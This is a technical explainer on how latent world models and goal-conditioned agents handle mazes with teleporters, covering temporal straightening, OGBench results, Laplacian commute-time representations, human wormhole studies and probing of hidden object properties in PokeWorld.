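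In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) tested drifting noise of this kind on the moving dot from 2022. With negatives from other videos, errors in the dot's position grew as the noise became slower, nearly reaching the level of random guessing. Longer videos did not help. With negatives only from the same video, the encoder could ignore fixed noise, and position errors fell to about those of a network trained directly on the dot's position. The errors rose again when the noise drifted on roughly the timescale of the whole video, about 17 frames. Like the dot's position, such noise changes slowly enough to link neighbouring frames and quickly enough to distinguish distant ones. Longer videos reduced this peak but did not remove it at any length tested.

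## How does a teleport maze separate appearance from dynamics?

Unlike TwoRoom, Teleported-PointMaze has pairs of states that look far apart but are a single step from each other. Wang and colleagues built it to test whether their training method, temporal straightening, captures the dynamics of a maze or exploits its appearance.

### The rules of the maze

The starting point is PointMaze, a physics simulation in which the agent is a ball and the actions are forces along the horizontal and vertical axes of the picture. Unlike the dot in TwoRoom, the ball has velocity and inertia. In Teleported-PointMaze the top, bottom and left boundaries are ordinary solid walls, but a region near the right wall triggers the teleporter. At each step the simulator works out where the ball would go. If the new horizontal position $x$ lies beyond a threshold, the simulator makes three changes before the next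 step:

- It resets $x$ to the left border of the maze.
- It keeps the vertical position $y$.
- It sets the horizontal velocity $v_x$ to its absolute value $|v_x|$, so that it points right.

A ball that crosses the threshold is usually already moving right, so the change of velocity has no effect. It would matter if the ball had just bounced back, because its leftward velocity would otherwise carry it into the solid left wall. With the rule, the ball enters on the left and continues to the right, so a steady push to the right takes it across the maze repeatedly, always at about the same height if nothing is in the way.

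The teleporter works only from right to left. A ball that pushes left at the left border hits a wall, so going from the right border to the left takes one step, but going back means crossing the whole maze. Apart from the added vertical dimension, this maze is the same as the corridor with a one-way jump, where no symmetric distance could match the travel times.

Wang and colleagues say the maze creates states that look similar, such as those near walls, but have very different temporal distances. This description fits a fast ball better than a slow one. For a slow ball, the teleporter mainly shortens trips between places that look far apart, often greatly, and it hardly ever makes a trip longer because the ordinary routes stay open. A picture shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so a ball drifting left and a ball rushing right can look identical just before the threshold, although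 one will shortly be on the other side of the maze.

### Heatmaps and one pair of trajectories

The evidence from this maze consists of heatmaps. Wang and colleagues chose a target position and measured the squared latent distance between its embedding and that of every other position, colouring small values blue and large values red. Beside these heatmaps they show the true route lengths, taking the teleporter into account, which they calculated with A-star, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths on a grid. The heatmaps from the straightened model look much more like the A-star map than those from the model without straightening.

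Heatmaps are useful evidence because they show the distances directly, without the predictor or the planner. However, this comparison was by eye, and Wang and colleagues give no correlation. Straightening also brings the heatmaps of ordinary mazes closer to A-star distances, so part of the resemblance may be unrelated to the teleporter. Only a small part of each map tests the teleporter directly. For example, if the target is near the left border, positions near the right border should be blue.

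The other evidence is a pair of trajectories. With straightening, the ball uses the teleporter and reaches its target within the step limit, but without it the ball gets stuck in a corner. Wang and colleagues call the successful run representative, but they report no success rate for this maze, so it is unclear how often either model succeeds.

A single pair of runs is weak evidence because results can vary a lot between trained copies of the same model. In *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six copies of each model, each with a different random seed. For one method, the copies' success rates on distant goals in an ordinary U-shaped maze averaged 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) reports success rates for a version of TwoRoom with a teleporter, but the teleporter's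 destination is random.

### The curvature loss

Temporal straightening adds a term to the training loss that penalises turns in the path of embeddings. For three consecutive embeddings from a recording, $z_t$, $z_{t+1}$ and $z_{t+2}$, the two changes between them are

$$v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}$$

and the curvature loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between these changes:

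$$\mathcal{L}_{curv} = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}$$

The loss is 0 if the path continues straight, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times this loss, where $\lambda$ is a weight. The idea comes from the hypothesis that the human brain transforms natural video into straighter internal paths.

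The loss depends on the directions of the two changes but not on their lengths, so a jump across the whole latent space adds nothing to the loss if it continues in the same direction. When the ball stands still, there is no direction to compare, so the version Ren and colleagues use skips steps with almost no movement.

This loss depends on the dynamics because it uses the frames in the order they were recorded. Suppose the encoder maps only position, so that embeddings lie along a line from the left border to the right. During a teleport, the path of embeddings runs right, jumps back to the far left and runs right again. Each of these two reversals gives the maximum loss of 2. Training can lower the loss by bending the line until its right end comes round to its left end. Because the teleporter preserves height, doing this at every height in an open room would be like rolling a sheet of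 paper into a tube.

The prediction error gives no comparable reason to join the edges, since forecasts can be exact with either layout. Discussing the stop-gradient method, Ren and colleagues note that a perfectly predictable rotation also allows a curved path with no prediction error. Wang and colleagues use this method to prevent collapse. It treats the embedding to be predicted as fixed during each update.

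### A lap of twenty steps

An idealised example, not a result from a trained model, shows how large the incentive could be. A ball always moves right through 20 evenly spaced positions, numbered 0 to 19. It crosses the maze in 19 steps, and the twentieth step teleports it from position 19 back to position 0. One lap contains 20 steps and 20 angles between successive steps.

If the embeddings lie on a straight line, 18 of the angles are zero. The other two are the reversals before and after the jump, so the lap costs 4. If the embeddings lie evenly around a circle, the path turns by 360/20 = 18 degrees at every step, and the lap costs about 0.98:

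$$\text{line: } 18 \times 0 + 2 \times 2 = 4, \qquad \text{circle: } 20\,(1 - \cos 18^\circ) \approx 0.98$$

No arrangement has a lower loss than the circle. A closed path must turn through at least 360 degrees in total, in any number of dimensions, and dividing the turn equally among the 20 angles gives the lowest sum. Training could reach the circle gradually. Bending the line into a half circle, with the jump running straight back between its ends, lowers the loss to about 2.27, and bending it further keeps lowering it. Only a perfectly straight line would give training no gradient to bend it either way, because the cosine is flat at an exact reversal.

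Low curvature alone does not put the two edges close together. Stretching the jump and the step directly opposite it by the same amount would leave every angle of the 20-sided figure at 18 degrees and the curvature loss at 0.98, but the edges could be any distance apart. If all 19 steps across the floor have the same length in the latent space, the jump must have that length too, so the edges end up close. An encoder that treats all parts of the floor alike could plausibly produce equal steps, but the curvature loss does not require them.

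The result also depends on how often the training recordings contain a jump. Bending the line adds a small cost wherever the ball goes straight ahead, and saves cost only where it teleports. Suppose the ball continues straight ahead $K$ times for every jump, and the encoder bends the line into an arc that turns by an angle $\varphi$ at each position. The cost per jump is then

$$K(1 - \cos\varphi) + 2(1 + \cos 9\varphi)$$

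In the lap, $K$ is 18 and the circle has the lowest curvature loss. If $K$ is 162 or more, the straight line has the lowest. Each place where the ball turns back on itself contributes 2 in every layout, so these places don't affect the comparison. If the recordings mostly show the ball wandering about the middle of the maze, the curvature loss could therefore favour keeping the two edges apart, and increasing $\lambda$ would not change which arc has the lower curvature loss.

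In Wang and colleagues' main experiments on models that keep a separate embedding for each patch of the picture, the loss and the planner use different embeddings. The curvature loss applies to a learned summary of 128 numbers, while the planning cost uses the patch embeddings, typically 14 by 14 patches with 8 numbers each. They found that this makes the summary much straighter without forcing the patch embeddings to be as straight. The lap explains why straightening could join the edges, but experiments would have to measure whether it does so in the embeddings used for planning.

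### The cost of joining a one-way teleporter

An encoder that did join the edges would represent trips through the teleporter well and some other trips badly. Suppose the ball is at position 0 and its goal is position 19. It needs 19 steps, but on the circle it starts right next to the goal. Moving right initially increases the latent distance, which doesn't return to its starting value until the ball reaches position 18. A planner that scores only the final predicted state, and looks fewer than 18 steps ahead, would therefore get its best score by keeping the ball still. A straight line represents this trip correctly but places positions 19 and 0 as far apart as possible, even though a ball at 19 can reach 0 in one step.

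Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that squared latent distance is symmetric, so their heatmaps cannot fully capture the one-way rule. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) shows the practical risk in a different teleport maze, where a symmetric representation placed the entrances and exits together and steered the ball towards a teleporter that could leave it trapped.

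A latent distance based on the shortest round trip would favour neither direction, but it would place the two edges as far apart as any pair of positions in the maze. In the lap, the shortest round trip between positions 0 and 19 takes 19 + 1 = 20 steps. Two positions half a lap apart also need 20 steps, because walking back takes as long as going round, and no pair needs more. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* uses the average round-trip time instead, but its proof that squared latent distance can match this time assumes reversible dynamics, which a one-way teleporter does not have. If a heatmap shows a short distance across the teleporter, that distance matches the one-step trip from right to left but not the 19-step return.

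### What a successful plan leaves open

If the ball uses the teleporter, some part of the model has learned the dynamics, but it may be only the predictor. Suppose the encoder records only the ball's position, so the two edges are far apart in the latent space, while the predictor has learned that a ball beyond the threshold reappears on the left. The ball starts near the right border, and the goal is near the left. When the planner tries a sequence of pushes to the right, the predictor forecasts an embedding that matches the goal's, so the planning cost is zero. The planner therefore chooses the teleporter, even though the encoder places the two edges far apart.

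This works whenever the goal lies within the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. In Wang and colleagues' usual set-up, every goal is reachable within 25 steps and the planner looks 25 steps ahead, in five predictions of five steps each. If the predictor is accurate and the search is thorough, the planner can then succeed with almost any distance that is zero at the goal. The distance has some influence when the planner replans during a run, because the cost then also includes the predicted states along the way. With a position-based encoder, approaching the right border would temporarily raise that cost.

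The failed run is just as hard to interpret, because a ball stuck in a corner may reflect a weak search rather than a misleading distance. Wang and colleagues mainly search by gradient descent, which follows the effect of small changes in the actions. In a latent space organised by position, a slightly harder push to the right moves the predicted ball farther from a goal on the left, until the push is hard enough to trigger the jump. Random sampling can find such a push directly. The search method mattered even in an ordinary U-shaped maze, where a planner using the frozen DINOv2 encoder reached 35% of goals by gradient descent and 88% by the cross-entropy method.

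Straightening can also affect planning through the predictor. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) found that penalising curvature makes the predicted next embedding less sensitive to the choice of action. Directly scaling the differences that actions produce in a frozen model changed which plans the cross-entropy method selected and how often the agent succeeded. The encoder stayed the same, so a change in success after straightening need not come from better distances between states.

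Replanning can hide errors in both the distance and the predictor, since the planner gets a new picture after every few actions. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that, on PointMaze with a small search budget, one world model reached 89.6% of goals with replanning and 61.8% when it planned only once. For another model, the figures were 82.6% and 56.9%.

The results of Ren and colleagues in an ordinary U-shaped maze show how far success and distance can diverge. They measured the rank correlation between latent distance and the length of the shortest path, and separately measured success on distant goals:

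| Training method | Rank correlation with path length | Success on distant goals |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 65.0% |
| Stop-gradient with the curvature loss | 0.95 | 88.0% |
| Stop-gradient with a minimum spread in every direction | 0.15 | 95.8% |

The method with the highest success had the lowest correlation overall, but for pairs of positions at most one maze cell apart, its correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.67 with the curvature loss. Ren and colleagues conclude that success is more closely related to the smoothness of latent paths than to the overall ranking of distances, which makes sense for a planner that replans often and compares nearby options. A model could likewise do well in Teleported-PointMaze without placing the two edges of the maze close together.

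### Switching the teleporter off

A stronger experiment would use two versions of the maze that look identical, one with a working teleporter and one where the right-hand threshold acts as a solid wall. Researchers would train the same model separately on recordings from each version, then give both encoders the same pairs of pictures and compare the distances between their representations. Any consistent difference would have to come from the recordings. These differ in their transitions but may also differ in where the ball spends its time, so researchers should match the number of frames from each part of the maze. They should also report how many jumps the recordings contain, because the effect of the curvature loss depends on it.

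The most informative measurement would be the latent distance between the right and left borders at the same height. Each trained model has its own scale, so this distance should be divided by another from the same model, such as the distance between two positions half a lap apart. In the 20-step example, this ratio is 19/10 = 1.9 on a straight line and about 0.16 on a circle. An encoder that follows appearance should have about the same ratio in both versions of the maze. If straightening captures the jump, the ratio should be lower in the version with the teleporter on. In a model trained without the curvature loss, it should fall less or not at all.

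Planning tests need goals beyond the planner's horizon, so that it can't find a sequence of moves that ends at the goal and has to rely on distance. Suppose the ball is at position 13 and the goal is at position 1. The route through the teleporter takes eight steps, and walking back takes 12. A planner that looks five steps ahead can get the ball to position 18 or position 8. If the positions are laid out on a straight line, position 8 is closer to the goal, so the planner turns left even if its predictor is perfect. If they are laid out on a circle, position 18 is three steps from the goal and position 8 is seven, so the planner goes right. A planner that looks eight steps ahead would find the teleporter route with either layout.

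The experiment also needs a step limit between the lengths of the two routes, such as ten steps here. Without one, a ball that ignores the teleporter would still arrive eventually and count as a success. For a perfect predictor and a planner that looks five steps ahead and judges only the final state, the two layouts give these results when the teleporter is on:

| Test | Edges far apart (line) | Edges joined (circle) |
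|---|---|---|
| Distance between the edges, relative to half a lap | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| From 18 to 1, three steps through the teleporter | Uses the teleporter | Uses the teleporter |
| From 13 to 1, eight steps through the teleporter | Walks left and exceeds the limit | Uses the teleporter |
| From 0 to 19, which takes 19 steps | Walks right and arrives | Stays at the left border |

The last test is useful because a model whose encoder joins the edges does worse on it. A better predictor or a more thorough search might explain why a straightened model uses the teleporter more often, but neither would normally explain why it also starts to fail on trips from the left border to the right. If it failed on those trips only when the teleporter was on, that would be good evidence that the encoder had joined the edges.

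A common way to choose a start and goal is to take two states from the same random recording, a fixed number of steps apart. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) points out that in PointMaze the ball often gets stuck in a corner, which leaves the two states close together and inflates the success rate. Wang and colleagues left the U-shaped maze out of their tests with goals 50 steps away for a similar reason. *AdaJEPA* (2026) instead picks random pairs of maze cells and keeps only those more than three cells apart in a straight line. Straight-line distance is not enough when the maze has a teleporter, because two cells at opposite edges may be one step apart. The researchers should select goals by the length of the shortest route with the teleporter on, and also record the length with it off.

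Researchers could also swap parts between the two versions to find out what the encoder contributes. They would train an encoder with the teleporter off, freeze it, and train a new predictor on its embeddings with the teleporter on. If this combination used the teleporter as often as a model trained entirely with it on, that behaviour would not require an encoder that had learned the jump. A frozen DINOv2 encoder would provide a further check. Its distances are the same in both versions, so any change in success must come from the rest of the system.

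Finally, the experiment should report success rates over several independently trained models. Wang and colleagues' figures for ordinary mazes show variation across three random samples of test cases, not between trained models. Ren and colleagues provide a better template. They trained six copies of each model and tested each copy with three planning seeds, usually on 50 episodes per seed, after choosing the training settings on a separate planning seed. They also required distant goals to be at least three maze units from the start. Using this procedure with the teleporter on and off would show whether the two versions differ by more than two copies of the same model do.

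## What do other experiments with teleporters test?

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of tests for agents that learn to reach goals from recordings alone, includes mazes with teleporters that lead to a random place. These mazes test whether an agent mistakes a lucky jump for a reliable route, and a good agent usually avoids the teleporters. The teleporter in Teleported-PointMaze is one a good agent uses, and it always leads to the left border.

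### Two entrances and three exits

The maze has two teleporter entrances, which Park and colleagues call black holes, and three exits, which they call white holes. An agent that enters a black hole immediately appears at a white hole, with each equally likely. One white hole is in a dead end that the agent cannot leave. The maze is the same size as the benchmark's "large" maze, which has no teleporters, so the two are useful to compare.

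For most of these mazes, the agent learns from a million recorded steps. In the "navigate" recordings, a noisy controller walks from one random target to the next for 1,000 steps at a time. Each "stitch" recording lasts 200 steps and covers at most four cells of the maze, so the agent may have to combine up to eight of them to reach a distant goal. The score is the percentage of test runs that reach the goal, averaged over five pairs of start and goal positions.

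In OGBench's PointMaze, the agent receives its coordinates instead of an image, so the scores cannot show whether an image encoder follows appearance. A method can still make a similar mistake by treating nearby coordinates as close in time. The benchmark also includes AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through the same kinds of maze, and a version of AntMaze with camera images.

### When a lucky jump looks like a short route

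Suppose an agent can walk to its goal in 20 steps or use a teleporter. Half the time, the teleporter route reaches the goal in 3 steps. The other half, it leaves the agent in a trap for good. Which route looks better depends on how the agent compares them:

| Measure | Walking | Teleporter | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible steps | 20 | 3 | Teleporter |
| Average steps on trips that arrived | 20 | 3 | Teleporter |
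| Chance of arriving | 100% | 50% | Walking |
| Average steps, counting a trapped trip as 1,000 | 20 | 501.5 | Walking |

Many agents use a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, and value an arrival after $T$ steps at $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking is worth $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ and the teleporter $0.5 \times 0.99^3 \approx 0.49$. Walking is better whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.96. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking is worth 0.12 and the teleporter 0.36, so an agent that discounts this heavily should risk the teleporter.

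An agent can learn to prefer the teleporter even when it should walk. Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), the method of Wang, Torralba and colleagues, increases the learned distances between random pairs of states but keeps any two successive states in a recording at most about one step apart. A single recorded jump from the entrance to the good exit therefore limits that distance to about one step, however rarely the jump happens. By the triangle inequality, the learned distance for the whole trip is then at most 3 steps. Jumps into the trap do not raise this limit, so QRL learns the fewest steps the trip could take.

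Other methods are optimistic for a different reason. They estimate how good each state is by expectile regression, which gives an error weight $\kappa$ if the recorded outcome was better than the estimate and $1-\kappa$ if it was worse. When $\kappa$ is above one half, the estimate leans towards the better outcomes. This helps if outcomes differ because the recorded agent chose well on some occasions and badly on others. At the teleporter, though, they differ only by luck. If $v_1$ is the value of the good outcome and $v_0$ the value of the trap, and each happens half the time, the estimate settles at

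$$\kappa v_1 + (1-\kappa) v_0$$

With $\kappa = 0.9$, the method treats a 50% chance as a 90% chance. The teleporter's estimated value is then $0.9 \times 0.97 \approx 0.87$, which is higher than the 0.82 for walking. A method can avoid this error by estimating each action's average result over its random outcomes before favouring the best actions.

### Quasimetric learning in the teleport maze

Park and colleagues trained eight copies of each of six methods. These are the average scores in PointMaze with stitch recordings:

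| Method | Large maze | Giant maze | Teleport maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRL | 84% | 50% | 9% |
| GCIVL: expectile regression on states | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| GCIQL: the same with a separate estimate for actions | 31% | 0% | 25% |
| HIQL: GCIVL with intermediate goals | 13% | 0% | 34% |
| CRL: contrastive learning | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GCBC: imitation of the recordings | 7% | 0% | 31% |

QRL was the only method to reach any goals in the giant maze, where routes are longest. The triangle inequality probably helped, since it lets a method combine short recordings to estimate a long trip. In the teleport maze, the same property spreads the effect of a lucky jump to every route that includes that jump. With navigate recordings, QRL's score fell from 86% in the large maze to 4% in the teleport maze.

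Park and colleagues attribute low scores in the teleport mazes to optimism in methods that estimate only the value of states, naming QRL and HIQL. But optimism alone doesn't explain the ranking, because GCIVL also estimates only the value of states and had the best score of the six methods in this maze.

Random jumps may also raise scores by sometimes carrying an agent across a maze it cannot navigate. GCIVL scored 12% in the large maze and 44% in the teleport maze. GCBC, which only copies recorded actions and estimates no distances, rose from 7% to 31%. GCIVL's 44% is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to handle the risk.

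QRL's collapse is also specific to PointMaze. In AntMaze with stitch recordings, it scored 18% in the large maze and 24% in the teleport maze. With camera images, it scored close to zero in the ordinary AntMazes too, so its low scores in the teleport version are not evidence that teleporters caused the failure.

### Path mirages

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this failure a path mirage, in which an agent commits to a route because some recorded trips along it happened to succeed. They tested the effect of chance directly by building versions of the AntMaze teleport maze with zero to four teleporter entrances and making new recordings in each. The controller that made the recordings planned its routes as if the teleporters did not exist.

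With navigate recordings, HIQL did well without teleporters and got much worse as more were added. With stitch recordings, it failed to reach the goals without teleporters but reached about 33% of them with teleporters. That is the probability of landing at one particular exit out of three, and Bae and colleagues conclude that HIQL was relying on chance jumps. Adding random teleporters can raise or lower a score, depending on how well the agent finds its way without them.

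The paper's own method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), uses a network to forecast the next five actions and states. It picks landmarks from among the states where this forecast is least certain, which include the areas around the teleporters. Before sending the agent to a landmark, the method checks every region that recorded trips reached from there. If the goal is unreachable from even one of those regions, the planner rules out the landmark and takes another route. In the example above, it would choose the 20-step walk.

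BGP reached 98% and 99% of goals in the two PointMaze teleport tests and 90% to 93% in the three AntMaze ones. The way it judges routes mattered most. When Bae and colleagues replaced only that with an ordinary estimate of travel time between landmarks, average success over two AntMaze tests fell from 91.2% to 44.3%. Choosing landmarks at random reduced it only to 69.4%.

The main scores use the best settings found in a search. With settings picked at random, the expected score in one AntMaze teleport test fell from 90% to 65%, still above HIQL's 42%. The rule is also very cautious, because any chance of a trap, however small, makes the penalty infinite. It would reject a teleporter that fails once in a thousand jumps, just as it would reject one that fails half the time, even if the only alternative were a very long walk.

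Planning with landmarks is not enough by itself. Kobanda and colleagues combined a quasimetric, trained much as in QRL, with landmarks that repel one another to spread through the maze. In PointMaze with stitch recordings, this method reached 99% of goals in the giant maze but 35% in the teleport maze. They report that random jumps made it harder to spread the landmarks evenly. The quasimetric's optimism is another likely cause, since their training rule also limits the distance across any recorded jump to about one step.

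### The Laplacian representation

The Laplacian representation avoids treating a rare jump as an ordinary step by using averages over a random walk. It starts from a graph in which each state is a point and links join states that follow one another. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of the link between states $i$ and $j$, which is larger for more likely transitions, and let $d_i$ be the total weight of the links at $i$. A random walker at $i$ moves to $j$ with probability $w_{ij}/d_i$. The graph Laplacian $L$ is an operation that compares each state with its neighbours. For any function $f$ that gives each state a number,

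$$(Lf)(i) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\bigl(f(i) - f(j)\bigr)$$

An eigenvector $u_m$ of $L$ is a function that $L$ only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue $\lambda_m$. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little across strong links, so they tend to separate whole rooms or regions. Those with larger eigenvalues show finer detail. A state's embedding lists its values in these eigenvectors, except the first, which is the same everywhere. The scaled version divides each value by $\sqrt{\lambda_m}$.

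Squared distance between the scaled embeddings is proportional to commute time, the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one state to another and back. To see why, let $h_b(i)$ be the average number of steps from $i$ to a fixed state $b$. One step leads to a neighbour, and the rest of the trip starts from there, so for every $i$ other than $b$,

$$h_b(i) = 1 + \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{d_i}\,h_b(j)$$

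Multiplying by $d_i$ and rearranging gives $(Lh_b)(i) = d_i$. The values of $Lh_b$ must add up to zero over all states, because each link contributes the same difference once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At $b$ itself the value must therefore be $d_b - V$, where $V$ is the sum of all the $d_i$. The same holds for trips to another state $a$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

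$$L(h_b - h_a) = V(e_a - e_b)$$

where $e_a$ is 1 at state $a$ and 0 elsewhere. Now write $h_b - h_a$ as a sum of eigenvectors. Since $L$ multiplies $u_m$ by $\lambda_m$, the coefficient of $u_m$ must be $V\,(u_m(a) - u_m(b))/\lambda_m$. Finally, take the value of $h_b - h_a$ at $a$ and subtract its value at $b$. On the left this gives $h_b(a) + h_a(b)$, which is the commute time $c(a,b)$, and on the right it gives

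$$c(a,b) = V \sum_m \left(\frac{u_m(a)}{\sqrt{\lambda_m}} - \frac{u_m(b)}{\sqrt{\lambda_m}}\right)^2$$

The ten-cell corridor provides a check. An agent that moves by coin toss takes 24 steps on average to get from cell 2 to cell 5 and 36 to return, so the commute time is 60 steps. Each cell has two possible moves of weight 1, so $V$ is 20. The squared latent distance between cells three steps apart is 3, and multiplying it by $V$ also gives 60.

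In this corridor the squared distances add up from cell to cell, so every step in the latent space is at a right angle to the one before. The distances still put all the cells in the right order, so a path of embeddings can follow the dynamics without being straight.

In large, well-connected graphs, the commute time between two states depends mostly on how many links they have and hardly at all on where they are. This happens because a random walker's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point long before it reaches its target. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* addresses this problem by keeping only the 32 eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues, which preserves the large-scale layout.

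### A planner that loses the direction of travel

That paper's planner, ALPS, clusters states by their scaled embeddings and finds the shortest chain of clusters from start to goal. It then uses the cross-entropy method to steer towards the centre of each cluster in turn, minimising an objective that consists mainly of squared latent distance.

An experiment without teleporters shows how well these distances can follow the dynamics. The input image showed only a blurred dot for the agent, so information about the walls could come only from the recorded transitions. With a single cluster, the planner had to head straight for the goal while looking two steps ahead. It reached 94% of goals in a maze of hallways, 92% in a maze of rooms and 91% in a spiral. A similar planner with an embedding from contrastive learning reached 51%, 30% and 35%. In a spiral, walls separate many pairs of nearby positions,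 so a planner that followed appearance should have done badly there.

The derivation of commute time assumes that every link works equally well in both directions. When some links don't, a common solution is to average the transition probabilities of the two directions. For an OGBench teleporter, the probability of going from an entrance to a particular exit is 1/3, and the probability of going directly back is 0. Averaging makes both 1/6. The exit in the dead end then has the same link to the entrance as the other exits, as if the agent could return from the dead end.

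In PointMaze with stitch recordings, ALPS reached 98% of goals in the giant maze and 13% in the teleport maze. All the teleporter entrances and exits were in one cluster, so the planner tended to use a teleporter whenever the goal was near an entrance or exit. The graph of clusters added to the problem because it links two clusters if the recordings contain a transition in either direction. The embedding captured the jump, which is part of the dynamics, but not its direction.

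This explanation fits the method's mathematics, but nobody has tested it by changing only the symmetry. The paper doesn't report how many failures ended in the trap. Losing the direction did less harm in other tests. In the PointMaze teleport maze with navigate recordings, ALPS scored 40%, close to the 45% of GCIVL, the best of the six earlier methods.

As a remedy, *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* suggests replacing commute time with hitting time, the average length of the one-way trip. But a random walker that can get trapped in a black hole may never arrive, so its average travel time is infinite. If that is true from every starting point, hitting time can't be used to rank them. A discounted version would avoid this problem because a trip that never reaches its destination would count as zero.

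### Teleporters in experiments with people

Psychologists studying human memory have used teleporters to separate two cues that usually agree, distance in space and distance in time. In *An Event Map of Memory Space in the Hippocampus* (Deuker, Bellmund and colleagues, 2016), volunteers learned the positions of objects along a route through a virtual city. Because the route included teleporters, two objects could be close in time but far apart in space. The researchers scanned the volunteers' brains before and after learning and compared the activity that each object produced in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. After learning, this activity was more similar for objects that a person remembered as close together, whether in space or in time.

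In *Wormholes in Virtual Space* (2017), Warren, Rothman and colleagues had people walk through a virtual hedge maze with two hidden wormholes, which moved and turned them without any visible break. People learned to use the routes through the wormholes. When asked to walk straight to a remembered place, they set off in directions biased by the wormholes, and no ordinary flat map could contain all of these directions. Warren and colleagues concluded that people remember something like a graph, with rough distances and angles between neighbouring places, instead of one consistent map. As with a planner, though, behaviour alone doesn't show how much of this people had stored in memory and how much they worked out when choosing a direction.

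## Which controlled tests work without teleporters?

A teleporter changes what happens in a maze while most positions look the same. Researchers can run a similar test with objects by varying a property that affects how they move but not how they look. They can also change the appearance and keep the dynamics fixed, or make videos in which the appearance of a single frame is uninformative or misleading.

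### Objects that look the same but move differently

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built PokeWorld, a flat simulated arena where a robot finger pushes a round object. The object's mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$ differ from one recording to the next, but it always looks the same. Apart from some damping on contact, its velocity $v$ follows

$$m\,\dot v = k\,d^{3/2}\,n - \gamma m v + f_w$$

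where $d$ is how far the finger presses into the object, $n$ is the direction of the contact and $f_w$ is the force from the walls.

Each property matters at a different moment. Drag determines how quickly the object slows down when nothing touches it. After one second of gliding, the object still has 61% of its speed at the lowest drag in the data and 2% at the highest. Mass determines how much a push speeds the object up. Stiffness hardly changes the motion and mainly affects the force on the finger, which has a shorter, higher peak if the object is stiff.

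The world models in this study are JEPAs with about five million parameters. No single picture reveals the hidden properties, so Tan and colleagues probed the predictor's internal state, which summarises the last 16 steps. If a probe doesn't find stiffness there, the recordings may not contain enough information about it, or the training objective may not have required the model to keep it. To tell these apart, they also trained a separate network to estimate each property directly from the same 16 steps, using the true values as labels. Its score indicates how much about the property can be recovered from the recordings, and the probe's score shows how much is easy to read from the world model.

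These are the scores for periods when the finger touched the object. A score of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average:

| Inputs | Training targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Embeddings | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Pictures, finger motion, touch | Embeddings | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Pictures | Embeddings, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
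| Pictures, finger motion, touch | Embeddings, finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Object's path in the pictures | True values (direct estimate) | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Object's path, finger motion, touch | True values (direct estimate) | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

With all the sensors, the direct estimate of stiffness scored 0.78. A world model with the same inputs scored about zero when trained to predict only embeddings, but 0.50 when also trained to predict touch. The near-zero score was therefore caused by the objective, not a lack of data. Tan and colleagues explain that a property reduces squared prediction error only if knowing it changes the expected value of the target. Stiffness hardly changes future pictures, so keeping it barely reduces the error when a model predicts their embeddings.

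A low direct estimate is weak evidence that the data lack the information, because a world model can exceed it. The model that received only pictures and had to predict touch reached 0.43 for stiffness, while the direct estimate from pictures recovered no information about stiffness. That estimate used only the object's path, whereas the world model's pictures also showed the finger pressing into the object.

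Predicting further ahead also helped. When a model given only pictures had to predict the embeddings 4 and 16 steps ahead as well as the next one, the probe's score rose from 0.05 to 0.90 for the object's position and from 0.11 to 0.35 for its velocity. With weaker regularisation, the gain was smaller for position (0.85 to 0.99) and larger for velocity (0.30 to 0.64).

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. Before any training, a probe that read the force on the arm from the embeddings scored 0.91 on new tasks. After training to predict only embeddings, the score was −0.16, although the model still received the force as an input. As with the ball and bats in Pong, this training made the force harder to read than it was in the untrained network. When force was also a target, the score was 0.88.

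### Information that forecasts use

A probe can miss a property that the model's forecasts depend on. Tan and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each forecast changed with a property and divided this by the true effect. A score of 1 is correct, and 0 means the forecast does not change with the property. For gliding objects, the model with every sensor as input and target scored 1.04 for drag, even though a probe read drag from the model's state much less accurately than the direct estimate, which was nearly perfect on glides.

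A model trained with extra targets from which each property can be calculated had the opposite problem. The probe recovered drag almost perfectly, but the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag.

Forecasting the effect of a new action was harder still. Tan and colleagues trained small networks to predict how a push would change the object's final position, starting from the frozen state of the model with extra targets. Networks trained to predict future embeddings had a relative error of 0.34, which fell only to 0.33 when they were given the true mass, drag and stiffness. Networks trained directly on the change in position had an error of 0.19 without those values, so missing information was evidently not the main problem here.

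If a model in PokeWorld can tell two objects apart, it must have used their motion or the touch readings, since their pictures are identical. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports a preliminary test without this control. Its model's predictions took account of mass, but the heavy objects included a dumbbell and a brick, and the light ones a foam cube and a paper cup, so the model could have judged their mass by appearance.

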